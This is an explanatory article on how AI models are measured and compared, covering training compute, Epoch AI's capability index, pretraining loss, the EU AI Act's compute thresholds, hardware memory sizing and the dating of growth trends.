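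Analysts also have to decide which operations to treat as equivalent. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI counts low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones. Nesov says 8-bit operations run about 2 times as fast as 16-bit operations on older NVIDIA chips and 4.4 times as fast on the company's Rubin chips. Two training runs with equal operation counts can therefore differ considerably in cost.

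Researchers who test whether compute predicts performance should leave out the entries for which Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, because those estimates already assume this relationship.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because it cannot separate models that all score near zero or near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

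score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, not compute, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the curves matched the scores as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores connect their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. They fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of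 1.

The formula gives the scores below for the capabilities they estimated. The harder benchmark is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 33% |

GPT-5 is only 10 points ahead of GPT-4 on WinoGrande but scores more than five times as high on a harder benchmark, even though the difference in capability is the same in both cases.

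Epoch AI's published index rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios on this scale have no meaning, so GPT-5's roughly 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight. Results vary with the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation a model may use to answer, and test settings often differ from those in ordinary use. A single number also cannot show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

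### Why a score does not show its cause

Capability indices are calculated from test scores alone, with no information about how developers achieved them. Meta's Llama models show how many explanations one increase can have:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | 117.3–125.6 |
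| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 127.4 | 122.7–129.8 |

The two Llama 2 models differ mainly in size, so the gap between them is probably due to the larger model's extra parameters and the extra compute needed to train them. The later 70-billion-parameter models improved for other reasons. Llama 3 was trained on more than seven times as much data as Llama 2, but Meta also changed the data itself and the training methods, and the index doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 9-point gain.

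To separate compute from everything else, Ho and colleagues combined their capability estimates with estimates of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute when the training recipe stays the same. The average estimate from three Llama families, each with models of several sizes, is 0.168. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the recipe, including the training data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

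That factor is very uncertain. The estimate is 5 from the original Llama family, 4 from Llama 2 and about 20 from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The method also assumes that better recipes help equally at every scale.

Errors in compute estimates affect this calculation. If analysts overestimated a recent model's compute by a factor of four, correcting the error would raise the model's b by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, which is about nine months of progress at the estimated rate. If they overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than the central figure implies.

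Even measured perfectly, training compute would not capture these gains. Two models trained a year apart with 10²⁵ operations each would count as equal, although by the central estimate the newer one would match a model trained by the older methods with six times as much compute. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers, which has become important since developers began training models to write out long chains of reasoning.

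### Pretraining loss

Another measure is the loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently published this figure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common measure for developers and safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The loss improves when algorithms do, unlike parameter count and compute, and it does not require a collection of benchmarks.

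OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that improvement on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

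Pretraining loss and capability scores can diverge partly because the loss doesn't reflect later training, in which developers reward models for correct or helpful answers. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's figures show almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss is also hard to compare between Anthropic and OpenAI because they measure it on different data. Pretraining loss is therefore most useful for tracking one developer's base models over time.

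### Thresholds in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to all three measures but relies mainly on compute. Under Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model should count as having significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled examples). Significant generality helps to determine whether a model is "general-purpose", in which case its developer must document it and meet other obligations.

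The European Commission's 2025 guidelines turned this into a compute criterion. Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or generate images or video from text. A model with a billion parameters reaches that threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

The parameter and compute tests can give different results. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters falls short of the one-billion-parameter threshold but passes the compute threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, passes the parameter test but not the compute test. Passing these tests is not always enough, because the guidelines also exclude models that can do only a narrow task, however much compute they used.

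A higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, for which the annex sets no threshold, as well as the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users.

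DeepSeek V4 Pro's active parameter count implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The true figure is probably above the threshold, because this estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention layers, and the guidelines also count later training and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

The guidelines also use compute for modified models. A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, it compares the compute used for the modification with a third of the relevant threshold.

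Under the Act's timetable, obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticises laws of this kind for assuming that larger-scale pretraining is the route to more capable models, when companies are turning to other methods. Algorithmic progress is also a problem for any fixed threshold. If compute requirements fall sixfold each year, a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation model with about 2.8 × 10²³ operations after two years. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in response to such improvements. Benchmark results would be closer to what the law is meant to address, but a developer can estimate compute before training and can only measure capability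 once there is a model to test.

### Sizing hardware

Suppose a company wants to run Llama 3 70B for 20 people at once, each with about 8,000 tokens of text, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. The memory calculation starts from the total parameter count. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the model's 70.6 billion parameters take up 141 gigabytes.

The model also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Each of its 80 layers has eight key heads and eight value heads of size 128, which makes 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes each, 160,000 tokens take up about 52 gigabytes. Together with the parameters, the total is 193 gigabytes, so the company needs at least three chips. Compressing the parameters to four bits each reduces the total to about 88 gigabytes, which fits on two chips.

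The company would not need training compute or capability scores for this. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would need the total parameter count to estimate memory and the active count to estimate speed. DeepSeek V4 Flash has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3 70B, but less than a fifth as many active ones. At equal precision, its parameters need four times the memory, but it does much less arithmetic per token.

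### Dating a growth trend

Someone who wants to know when progress sped up will get a different date from each measure:

| Measure | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2010 | doubling time falls from 21 months to about 6 |
| Training compute, largest systems | late 2015 | a new group appears about 100 times above the trend |
| Parameter count, language models | 2016–2018 | growth speeds up abruptly |
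| Capability index | April 2024 | growth rate almost doubles |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | loss falls about seven times as fast |

These dates describe different things, so they do not contradict each other. Training compute is the best measure of growth in the resources behind machine learning. The analyst should fit the trend with several starting dates and check whether it also holds for record-setting systems alone. Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same growth rate whether they started the deep learning era in 2010 or 2012, so an analyst cannot use their data to date the change more precisely than that.

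Measuring growth in what models can do requires capability scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

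The exact month is less certain. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Agreement between the index and time horizons is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers, and reasoning models are especially good at these.

### Comparing two current models

Capability scores are the first thing to check when choosing between two models. DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, released on 31 July 2026, scores 154.4 on Epoch AI's index (90% interval 152.2 to 156.1), while V4 Pro, released in April, scores 149.2 (147.5 to 151.2). The intervals do not overlap, so the updated Flash is very probably better at the kinds of task the index covers. If the update kept the original's 284 billion parameters, it has less than a fifth as many as V4 Pro, and choosing by size would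 have given the wrong answer. Choosing by training compute would also favour V4 Pro, because DeepSeek trained the original versions on nearly the same amount of data and V4 Pro has almost four times as many active parameters.

Other differences are too small to decide between models. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scores 156.4, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The buyer should then compare results on benchmarks close to the intended work, or test both models on a sample of it with the same prompts and compute limits. Parameter count matters again if the buyer plans to run the model on its own chips, or if the work depends on recalling obscure facts, on which V4 Pro's base model far outscored the original V4 Flash's.
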